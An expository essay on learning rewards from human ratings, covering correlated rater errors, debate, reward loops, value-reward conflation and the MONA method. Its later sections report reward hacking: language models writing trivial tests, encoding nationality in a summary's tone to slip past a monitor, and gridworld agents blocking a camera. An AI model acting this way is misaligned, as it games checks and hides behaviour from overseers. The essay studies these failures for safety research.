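When most raters tend toward the same wrong answer, taking a majority vote makes an error more likely. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer to a question. A single rater is right 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 raters is right only about 2% of the time.

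### Retraining on the learner's own output

Developers often train a reward model on ratings, train a policy against it, collect ratings of the new policy's outputs, and repeat. Ideally, each round corrects the errors in the reward model that the last policy exploited.

If a random error makes an action look too good, the learner tries it, gets new ratings, and discovers the mistake. A systematic overestimate also leads the learner to try the action, but the new ratings repeat the error. Random underestimates can last longer than random overestimates, because the learner avoids the action and collects no new ratings of it.

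Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that the loop can fail even with correct ratings. Let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score for an output $y$, and $U(y)$ the true score. If a single training step with learning rate $\eta$ corrects the squared error on this output, its score changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla r(y)\rVert^2,$$

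where the last factor measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. An overrated output therefore loses some of its score after retraining. A policy optimised with this in mind would avoid such outputs, but standard training treats the reward model as fixed and moves straight towards them. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the resulting data can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of removing them, which they call *alignment collapse*.

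In a small simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the true score was highest at one target point. Each round added five new samples, and the reward model trained on the latest 50. Standard training first moved the policy towards the target and then away from it. This reversal was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true scores, and a larger model often helped a lot. The failure seems to require both a reward model that can't fit all the cases at once and a policy that exploits it.

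Gauthier and colleagues then added the expected change in score to the training objective. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter language model, using a second model to supply the preferences and a third to judge the results on 817 questions. The version that compared scores before and after retraining won 242 comparisons with standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that could consult the source of the preferences directly won 440 and lost 256. The first gain is modest, and the second version needs information that developers usually lack.

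Both versions assume the preferences are correct, so neither addresses rater errors. If a rater repeats the same overestimate after every round, the score doesn't fall, so the comparison before and after retraining doesn't reveal the error.

### Raters that share their errors

Adding different raters removes only the errors that they don't share. If each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $m$ ratings has an error variance of

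$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. With $\rho=0.3$, a hundred raters are only about as accurate as three independent ones. If the shared errors are unbiased and independent between actions, an unlimited number of such raters would reduce the expected loss only from 0.16 to 0.12 in the twenty-step task with a standard deviation of 0.05.

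Systematic errors could be a serious problem when the raters are copies of one AI model. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to let AI agents do much of the research needed to make future AI systems safe. The agents may make correlated errors because they share weights, training data and training methods. Agents trained against the same reward model also inherit its biases. Human reviewers add their own biases, and a whole body of research may rest on one shared assumption.

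Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. For example, suppose the risk is 50% before anyone reads the papers. If the papers were independent and each halved the odds, together they would reduce the risk to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how such systems behave, a reader still thinks that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong after reading them, and the papers provide no evidence if the theory is wrong. The risk is then about 5%, fifty times as high, even if every paper's calculations are correct.

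They also expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Filtering alone has this effect. Suppose agents make 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 5% of the subtle ones. About 14 errors remain, so the work is much better overall, but the share of subtle errors has risen from 10% to 68%. Training that rewards whatever passes review could increase that share further.

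Bowkis and colleagues argue for these effects but don't measure the correlation between agents' errors, which could vary considerably between tasks. Two copies of a model might make the same conceptual mistake but different arithmetic slips, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many independent opinions a developer has.

### Assuming that most answers are right

If more ratings and raters can't remove systematic errors, a developer can try to design a procedure that tolerates some of them. One proposal comes from research on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides. Debate is meant to let the judge check a long argument without reading all of it, because the debaters point out the steps they dispute.

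The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. (This $\epsilon$ is a share of questions, not the size of an error in value.) One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of all questions as unreliable and replace the judge's answers to them with anything he likes.

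With unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds despite any set of errors of that size. An argument that depends on one observation fails if Bob can mark the question about it, but one that supports its conclusion in several independent ways may still hold, as long as Bob can't mark enough questions to block them all.

Bob can't list all his marked questions because there are far too many. Instead, the protocol keeps a copy of Bob from before the debate and asks it, starting fresh each time, whether to mark a given question. The protocol also samples questions at random to check that the copy doesn't mark too many. The copy must anticipate a great deal before the argument begins, and the proposal leaves open how to relax this requirement.

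A more basic difficulty is that "a fraction of all questions" depends on which questions are counted. The judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions that people normally face, but trained debaters might steer nearly every debate to that 1%. Developers could define $\epsilon$ over the questions that come up in debates, which they can record. But they would still have to assume that the judge is mostly right about those questions, and the questions change as the debaters train.

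A critic of the proposal asked how anyone could set $\epsilon$ by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers to check the judge's against. One reply is that larger teams with more expertise and time can often find better answers to a sample of questions. For example, if such a team finds no errors in the judge's answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, the judge's error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This works only if the developer can sample from the right distribution and the team doesn't share the judge's mistakes.

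The other reply is to increase $\epsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress, then reduce it slightly. This gives as much protection as the task allows, but that may not be enough. The proposal's defenders admit that this isn't an ideal way to choose a safety margin.

The same critic also doubted that many questions have arguments this robust. Suppose the judge were an oracle that reports whether any given program will eventually stop, and the debate were about one program. If $\epsilon$ is a share of all programs, it may cover every program whose behaviour bears on this one. Bob can then falsify every helpful answer, so Alice wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Questions for human judges may overlap more, so that Bob would have to mark many ordinary questions to block one argument. But an argument about something new and specialised may rest on very few questions,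 in which case the protocol would reject true claims along with false ones.

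## What goes wrong when a judgement of value is treated as a reward?

Even correct ratings can cause errors if the learner treats a value as a reward. A chess teacher who calls a move good may mean that it has just won a piece, or that it makes a win more likely. A gain that has already happened is a reward, and the learner should add up rewards over the game. A forecast of the final result is a value, which already covers the rest of the game, so a learner that adds up values counts the same future several times.

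Suppose the environment is predictable and a run goes exactly as the rater expected. The rating at step $h$ is then the sum of all rewards from step $h$ to the end, and the ratings of the whole run add up to

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{H}t\,r_t.$$

A reward counts once at the first step and $H$ times at the last. This uneven counting doesn't change the best policy in the twenty-step task, because careful actions still have the highest total, but it distorts comparisons between other policies. One hasty action at step 1 lowers all 20 ratings by 0.02 each, or 0.40 in total, while hasty actions at steps 19 and 20 lower the total by only 0.06. A learner that had to choose between these would take the two late hasty actions, although they reduce its chance of success twice as much.

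The distortion is worse when the learner controls how long a run lasts. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table, and the run ends when it does. One step from the table, success is almost certain, so an accurate rater gives a score close to 1. If the robot waits there for 100 steps, it collects about 100 points, while putting the cup down earns one more point and ends the run.

A rating may also be an advantage, which compares an action with the learner's usual choice. By the performance difference lemma, a learner can safely add up advantages if they are exact and the policy they are measured against stays the same. People's ratings may not meet either condition.

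### What people mean by praise

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier programs for learning from human trainers all heavily discounted future ratings. Most used a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99 but made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so a rating one second ahead counted only 13% as much as an immediate one. Their own earlier algorithm, TAMER, used $\gamma=0$. It predicts the trainer's rating for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, ignoring later ratings.

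Knox and Stone suspected that heavy discounting was necessary because people praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their programs couldn't clear ten lines a game. There is probably, then, some loop of states in which the rewards add up to a positive total. At $\gamma=1$, a learner can repeat this loop forever and collect unlimited reward, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. They call this the positive circuits problem. Mild discounting may not solve it, since a loop that earns 0.5 per step is still worth about 50 at $\gamma=0.99$.

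To test the idea, they fitted a model to the ratings of each of the 19 hill-climbing trainers and let a reinforcement learning program maximise the predicted ratings. With all 19 models at $\gamma=1$, and with 18 of them at $\gamma=0.99$, the car failed to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result. With every model, the car collected more predicted reward at $\gamma=1$ than at $\gamma=0$. Many of the programs drove well at first and then got worse as they learned to collect more predicted reward.

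These trainers had rated a program that considered only the next rating, and they might have treated a far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore each trained a robot in a 30-cell maze, with the robot using one of five discount factors ($\gamma$) during training. Trainers succeeded less often as $\gamma$ rose. The difference between $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$ was significant ($p=0.0006$), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Successful trainers used relatively more punishment at high discount factors, so people adapt to some extent. Even so, 35 of the 42 final models contained a loop with a positive total.

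Both experiments support strong discounting in tasks that end at a goal, but they don't show what the trainers meant. A trainer who judges an action's prospects and one who only wants to be encouraging can both create positive loops.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether ratings also depend on the learner's usual behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells, and rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two runs, some participants saw the dog walk through the forbidden cells, some saw it take a detour that was safe but not the shortest route, and some saw it take the best route. In the third run, every dog took the detour.

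The first step of the detour received an average rating of 9.8 from people who had seen worse behaviour before, −18.3 from people who had seen the same behaviour, and −10.8 from people who had seen better. People therefore praised or punished the same action depending on what the dog had done before. An action's advantage can also change sign depending on the learner's current behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action has an advantage of +0.5 while the learner always takes the worst action, and −0.5 once the learner always takes the best.

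The ratings don't match the advantage exactly. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet it received the lowest average rating. The participants may have compared the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with what they wanted it to do.

MacGlashan and colleagues then designed an algorithm, COACH, that treats each rating as an advantage, so a positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. They compared it with TAMER and with Q-learning, which adds up future rewards, in a simulated grid task with 99 runs for each combination of algorithm and feedback. When the feedback rewarded each correct action, TAMER and COACH did well, but Q-learning did badly because it learned to avoid finishing. When the feedback was the advantage over the learner's current policy, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs never improved. When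 the feedback was an ordinary reward for reaching the goal, Q-learning did best. The version of COACH they tested couldn't credit earlier actions for a late reward, and it needed a memory of those actions to behave reasonably.

Praise can discourage the behaviour it is meant to reinforce. In one experiment, a trainer gave a TAMER robot many rapid rewards for standing still near a ball, and later gave it a single reward for doing so again. The robot moved away because it treated the single reward as a new estimate of the value of standing still, and that estimate was lower than its old one.

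### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Developers often learn a reward from comparisons. A rater sees two short segments of behaviour and chooses the better one, and the training program fits a score to each action. The usual model assumes that the probability of choosing segment 1 is $\sigma(G_1-G_2)$, where $G_i$ is the total reward in segment $i$ and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. But people may consider more than the rewards in the segment. If every step has a reward of −1, two steps towards a goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, yet most people would prefer the steps towards the goal.

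*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if raters instead compare segments by the sum of each segment's optimal advantages $A^{\star}$, which are relative to the best policy. The training program then learns $A^{\star}$ but treats it as a reward.

If the program learns $A^{\star}$ exactly, mistakenly treating it as a reward does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so a run's total is at most 0 and reaches 0 only if every action is optimal. A learner that maximises the total therefore follows an optimal policy, whatever the discount factor. It also tends to learn faster, because each score immediately shows whether the action was right. In simulated grid tasks, Q-learning needed less practice with the learned advantages than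 with the true reward.

With errors, the learner maximises something else. Let $\varepsilon_h$ now be the error in the estimated advantage $\hat A_h$ at step $h$. The performance difference lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_h \hat A_h\Big]=J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\star})+\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_h\varepsilon_h\Big].$$

The learner's objective is its true performance plus the sum of the errors along its path. If every run has $H$ steps, an error $c$ shared by all the scores adds the same total to each run, so it doesn't change how they rank. But if the learner can end a run early, it gains an extra $c$ for every step it continues. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't rule out such an error, because adding $c$ to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

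### A loop of three states

A small example shows how little error is enough. A courier walks from the depot to the road, then from the road to the customer's door. At the door it can deliver the parcel, which earns 1 and ends the run, or walk back to the depot. Each walk earns −0.01. The best policy delivers the first time it reaches the door, for a total of 0.98. Walking back adds three walks before the courier reaches the door again, so its true advantage is −0.03.

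Suppose the estimated advantage of every walk is 0.02 too high.

| Action | True advantage | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to road | 0 | 0.02 |
| Road to door | 0 | 0.02 |
| Deliver | 0 | 0 |
| Door to depot | −0.03 | −0.01 |

A greedy learner still behaves perfectly, because at the door, delivery scores 0 and walking back scores −0.01. A learner that maximizes the total score keeps walking, because each lap earns $0.02+0.02-0.01=0.03$. The task has no deadline, but training cuts each run off after $H$ steps.

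| Limit $H$ | Estimated total, delivering at once | Estimated total, circling | True total, circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 2.02 | −2.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 20.02 | −20.00 |

The apparent gain from circling and the true loss both rise by 0.01 for each extra step of the horizon. A larger reward for delivery wouldn't help if the errors in the advantages stayed the same, since delivery at the door would still have an advantage of 0. The greedy learner goes wrong only if the error exceeds 0.03, but the learner that adds up scores goes wrong when the error exceeds 0.01, because it collects the error three times per lap. Even if this second learner discounts later scores, it still prefers circling unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.37.

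If negative errors make every continuing action score too low, the learner may end a run as early as possible, even when the best policy would continue. Knox and colleagues predicted that the learner would avoid finishing if the loop with the highest estimated total reward had a positive total, and would try to finish if that total was negative. Whether this harms performance depends on whether the best policy for the task finishes.

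They checked the prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks with simulated preferences, comparing the learner that adds up scores with a greedy one. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, so the mistake was often harmless. The prediction held in 73 of those 75 runs, and in the other two both learners were close to optimal. The experiments are weaker evidence about human raters, because the simulated raters followed the advantage model exactly.

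One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there. In the courier task, the first two walks then score 0 and walking back still scores −0.01, so repeating the loop no longer raises the total score. In the 90 grid tasks, this made the two learners perform identically. Knox and colleagues don't recommend it in general, because it can change the best policy if the raters were reporting rewards.

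They suggest the less drastic remedy of including segments that continue past the end of a run, with zero reward for every step after the end. These give the program a fixed zero to judge the other scores against. In 30 random grid tasks, this moved the highest score in each state closer to zero but not all the way, so a bias towards or against finishing could remain.

### Means that look like ends

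An advantage subtracts the value of the current state, so waiting in a promising state earns nothing extra. If the value itself is used as the reward, a learner can earn a high score at every step by staying in a promising state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how serious this can be, using a three-state task that never ends.

The *common state* gives no reward. From there the learner can try to move on, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability $q$. Success leads to the *instrumental goal*, which costs 1 per step and where the learner can stay as long as it likes. From the instrumental goal it can move to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and its average reward per step is

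$$\frac{q(M-1)}{1+2q}.$$

The worst possible average is −1, which the learner gets by staying at the instrumental goal forever. The table uses $M=20$ and $q=1/15$ and sets the value of the common state to zero. (In an endless task, a state's value is the expected future reward above the long-run average.)

| State | Reward | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
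| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The instrumental goal is almost as valuable as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. If the learner treats these values as rewards, staying at the instrumental goal earns 16.8 per step, while the best policy earns an average of 2.1. The learner therefore stays, and its true average reward falls from 1.1 to −1.

A learned reward may contain only a little value. Marklund and colleagues write it as

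$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V^{\star},$$

up to a constant shift and scale, and call $\beta$ the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed degree above zero, however small, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $q$ make every policy that is optimal for $\hat r$ earn the worst possible average, −1. With $M=20$ and $q=1/15$, this happens once $\beta$ exceeds about 13%. With $M=1{,}000$ and $q=0.001$, about 0.2% is enough. The order of the choices matters, because in any one version of this task a sufficiently small $\beta$ does no harm.

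### How value leaks into a learned reward

Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary training can produce this error. Suppose a rater judges a segment by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, and compares single steps that start in the same state. Both steps include the starting state's reward, so it cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the two next states. A program built on the assumption that the rater counts only rewards will fit this difference as a difference in the rewards of those states. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant.

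This is complete conflation, and a much smaller $M$ is then enough to produce the worst outcome. With $q=1/15$, any $M$ above about 1.08 is enough. More comparisons of the same kind don't help. Longer segments contain more reward relative to the final value, so training on them produces a mixture of reward and value.

The theorems about the worst outcome cover only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in tasks where the learner can't visit highly rewarding states often but can stay in valuable states that give little or no reward. They leave a general theorem to future work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, because these are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

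Their evidence on more complex tasks comes from earlier Atari experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, a program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. In Private Eye, another program moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Both behaviours fit the theory, but the experimenters didn't measure how much value the rewards contained, and other errors may have contributed. In Private Eye, the learned reward also seemed to favour jumping towards the suspect and missing.

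Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and then gradually extends the time. If the learned reward is positive for each short success and the treatment ends when the patient recovers, the therapist can get more reward by repeating the first exercise than by helping the patient recover. A developer would probably notice this failure but might miss a subtler one.

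Similar behaviour appears in language models trained on scores for individual steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up step scores during training made a model produce more thinking steps without solving the problem. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before giving a final result. Its step scores rose while its success fell. When the experimenters reduced the weight of the step scores to zero partway through training, the model averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 from training on final results alone. The step scores in these examples rewarded useful-looking behaviour and weren't necessarily forecasts of value, so the examples support the general problem with loops more directly than the theory of conflation.

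### Learning the reward and the forecast separately

If raters judge both what has happened and what will happen next, the training program can try to learn the two separately. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a segment that ends in state $s_T$ by its *bootstrapped return*,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T),$$

and fit both $r$ and $V$ to the rater's choices. The learner then maximises only $r$.

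Using a separate $V$ can work even when the rater's forecasts are wrong. In one example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. The rater prefers a move to the left, wrongly believing that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will come back on the right, next to the treasure. A program that interprets this choice as a correct advantage may infer a large reward on the left. With a separate $V$, the program can attribute the preference to the rater's forecast and still learn that the reward is the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned $r$ gives the right preferences if the rater's choices are consistent with some fixed belief about how the future will unfold, whether or not that belief is true.

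The method also works if the rater counts only rewards, since $V$ can then be zero. But the rater has to compare longer segments or steps that start in different states. In the single-step comparisons that caused complete conflation, the reward cancels before the rater chooses, so no model can recover it from those choices.

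## Does optimising approval one step at a time contain rater errors?

A developer who can't separate rewards from forecasts can still stop the learner from adding up the forecasts by letting only the current score affect each choice, as TAMER did. In AI safety, this restriction is also meant to keep a learner from acquiring long plans that no overseer understands. An overseer here is a rater who trains the learner with approval, a forecast of how useful an action will be.

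*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) names the approval-directed agents that Paul Christiano described in 2014 as a forerunner. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after long thought, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The hope is that mistakes in the set-up will have mild effects. An overseer who rates carelessly gets careless behaviour, whereas a capable system with a slightly wrong goal may work against its owner. The drawback is that an action has to look good to the overseer as well as to the agent. In chess, the agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

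The ratings also have to reflect how much harm an action could do. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates driving onto a failing bridge −1,000, the expected rating is about −9, and the agent takes another road. DAgger had the same defect when it counted every disagreement equally, and AggreVaTe fixed it by using the cost-to-go.

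### One reward and one forecast

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Training considers each action separately and favours the one that maximises

$$r^{I}_h(s,a)+r^{A}_h(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner's own expected future reward takes the place of $r^A$.

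If $r^A$ is exactly the value of the next state when a teacher takes over, the sum is $Q'_h(s,a)$ and MONA is AggreVaTe's greedy step. Farquhar and colleagues use this to prove that MONA does at least as well as the teacher, and that it is optimal if the teacher is. In both proofs, performance means the recorded reward, which may not be what the developer wants.

AggreVaTe would find $r^A$ by having the teacher finish the run. MONA rules this out, so the overseer has to judge the action without seeing what it led to.

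A variant optimises over $M$ steps. Numbered so that $M=1$ gives plain MONA, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\gamma^{j}\,r^{I}(s_{h+j},a_{h+j})+r^{A}(s_{h+M-1},a_{h+M-1})\Big].$$

THOR's $k$-step objective has nearly the same form as MONA's, but MONA keeps the window short because a learner may collect the reward in ways the developer never intended.

This behaviour is called reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when it requires at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a learner might first disable a sensor and later benefit from the missing measurement.

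### What the learner has an incentive to control

The main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An action has a *control incentive* on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from the action, through that quantity, to something that counts towards the action's training objective.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, all later ones. Every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards. In MONA, an action still affects later states, but only the immediate reward and the approval count for that action. The agent therefore has a control incentive only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

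The agent no longer gains from disabling a sensor now for the sake of a reward ten steps later. It can still gain from misleading the overseer about the present action, because the approval is still among the things it has an incentive to influence. The theorem also assumes that the diagram is right to have no arrow from later states back to the approval.

Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it never occurs. A learner may end up with a disabled sensor by accident and then exploit it in a single step, or it may have learned the behaviour before this training began. Looking further ahead also doesn't always earn more reward. In one small task that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, a learner that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

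### Tests and loans

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments, each with two steps, on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same feedback and differed only in whether the second step's reward was also used to train the first.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the first model's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The prompt told the first model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it had little left to learn.

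After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote trivial tests. On a problem that required sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten seeds, MONA scored lower on the recorded reward but higher on hidden tests that checked the real task.

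Trivial tests are still correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA training didn't lead the model to write them. Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper. Lindner said the scoring model probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone, but he expected that the model would then keep whatever habits it started with, since nothing would push it towards or away from trivial tests. The protection therefore depends partly on the overseer scoring the plan's first step a little lower than an honest one, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the plan.

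In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, and whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

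The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, while the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on each application, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its score.

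The monitor didn't cause the model to conceal nationality. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid naming nationalities before this training.

A third experiment with language models was inconclusive. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways of colluding but went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

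### The camera and the hole

Two steps are too few to show how the horizon matters, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a 4-by-4 gridworld with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the bottom row, and the run ends when the camera detects a box going in. The developer wants one box in the hole. But a learner that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push both in, for a reward of 2 minus the move penalties.

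To simulate an overseer, the experimenters set a corrected reward of 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They calculated the best policy under this reward and used that policy's values as approval. They then added normally distributed noise to the values and varied the horizon $M$ from one step to the full 50-step run.

With exact approval, the one-step learner pushed in a single box, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. With noisy approval, the one-step learner often failed to get any box into the hole. Lengthening the horizon restored performance because it then included the real reward for a box, but at still longer horizons the learner blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, there was some intermediate horizon at which the learner performed well without blocking the camera.

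Noise hurts a one-step learner so much because the moves it compares usually differ little in value. A move in the wrong direction usually wastes two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so the action gap is about 0.02. At the noise level of 0.9 in one comparison, the one-step learner's choice between a right and a wrong move is nearly random. A box in the hole is worth 1, which is large enough to stand out once the learner looks far enough ahead to count it.

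This comparison also included a learner with no approval, which needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Very noisy approval can still be worse than none, because the learner that received it exploited the camera more than the learner without approval did.

The longest safe horizon depends on how long the exploit takes. In a version with four translucent boxes, the learner needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before exploitation appeared. A developer who doesn't know which exploits exist can't work out a safe horizon this way, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

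The formula for the $M$-step variant adds approval once, at the end of the window, but the paper describes a gridworld program that adds it to the reward at every step. If the approval is a value, a long window then counts the same future many times, as with the robot that waited beside the table. This could explain only part of the results for long horizons, since the learner also blocks the camera when ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the recorded reward alone.

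The experimenters repeated the comparison with a neural network. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the rates from their released data and then replaced exact approval with a learned version. One classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to exploitation, and the difference between their predictions served as approval.

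| Training | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings used a single seed. Heath points out that a learner that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to exploit the camera.

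A stronger test by Farquhar and colleagues started from a network that always blocked the camera. It learned the intended task under MONA in about as many steps as a new network needed. So MONA removes the reward for an exploit the learner already has, as well as keeping learners from discovering one.

The noise in these experiments was also a mild kind of error, because it gave each state an arbitrary score with no pattern across states. A human overseer's errors are more likely to follow a pattern, such as favouring whatever the camera shows.

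### Why measured outcomes bring the exploit back

Forecasts can be noisy, so Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing them with measurements in the loan task. After the learner wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the original model made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was correct. Training was still one-step, and no reward came from the learner's own later behaviour. Even so, the learner again wrote negative summaries for English applicants, which led the frozen model to reject them.

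AggreVaTe obtains its values this way, which removes forecasting errors but not errors in the reward. The loan task rewards decisions that depend on nationality, so an accurate measurement gives the slanted summary the highest score. An overseer who forecasts that a neutral summary will be more useful mispredicts the recorded reward but correctly judges what the developer wants. Measurement is the better source of approval when the reward is trustworthy and the forecasts aren't, and forecasting is better when the reverse is true.

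Many arrangements lie between these two. The most cautious overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, which rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the learner continues, which is how Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval in their main experiments. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders who noticed the coded nationality would correctly predict a high reward and recommend the exploit. If the learner finishes the run in a perfect simulator, most of the protection is lost.

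### What one-step training does to the bounds

The earlier bounds apply to MONA by a short argument that is not in the paper. Suppose that reward plus approval equals $Q'_h(s,a)+\varepsilon_h(s,a)$, with no error larger than $\varepsilon$. A learner that fits these scores perfectly and picks the highest-scoring action is the greedy learner described earlier, so it loses at most $2\varepsilon H$ compared with the teacher. One-step training therefore limits the loss but doesn't correct a systematic error, and the rater who is off by 0.011 in the twenty-step task still causes a loss of 0.40.

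MONA does prevent a learner from accepting lower-scored moves in order to exploit an error later. If the intended solution in the gridworld takes 6 moves and blocking the camera adds 10, the recorded totals are 0.94 for the intended solution and 1.84 for the exploit. A learner that optimises the whole run gains 0.90 by taking the detour. A one-step learner compares only the scores for the next move, and an accurate overseer scores the first move of the detour 0.02 lower. The one-step learner therefore makes that move only if the overseer's errors favour it by more than 0.02.

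This defence doesn't stop exploits that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA isn't designed to prevent this, and the penalty for long programs did so instead. Flattery in a single reply is another single-step exploit. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to detect and fix than multi-step ones. They advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but much smaller than the learner would need to do unacceptable harm.

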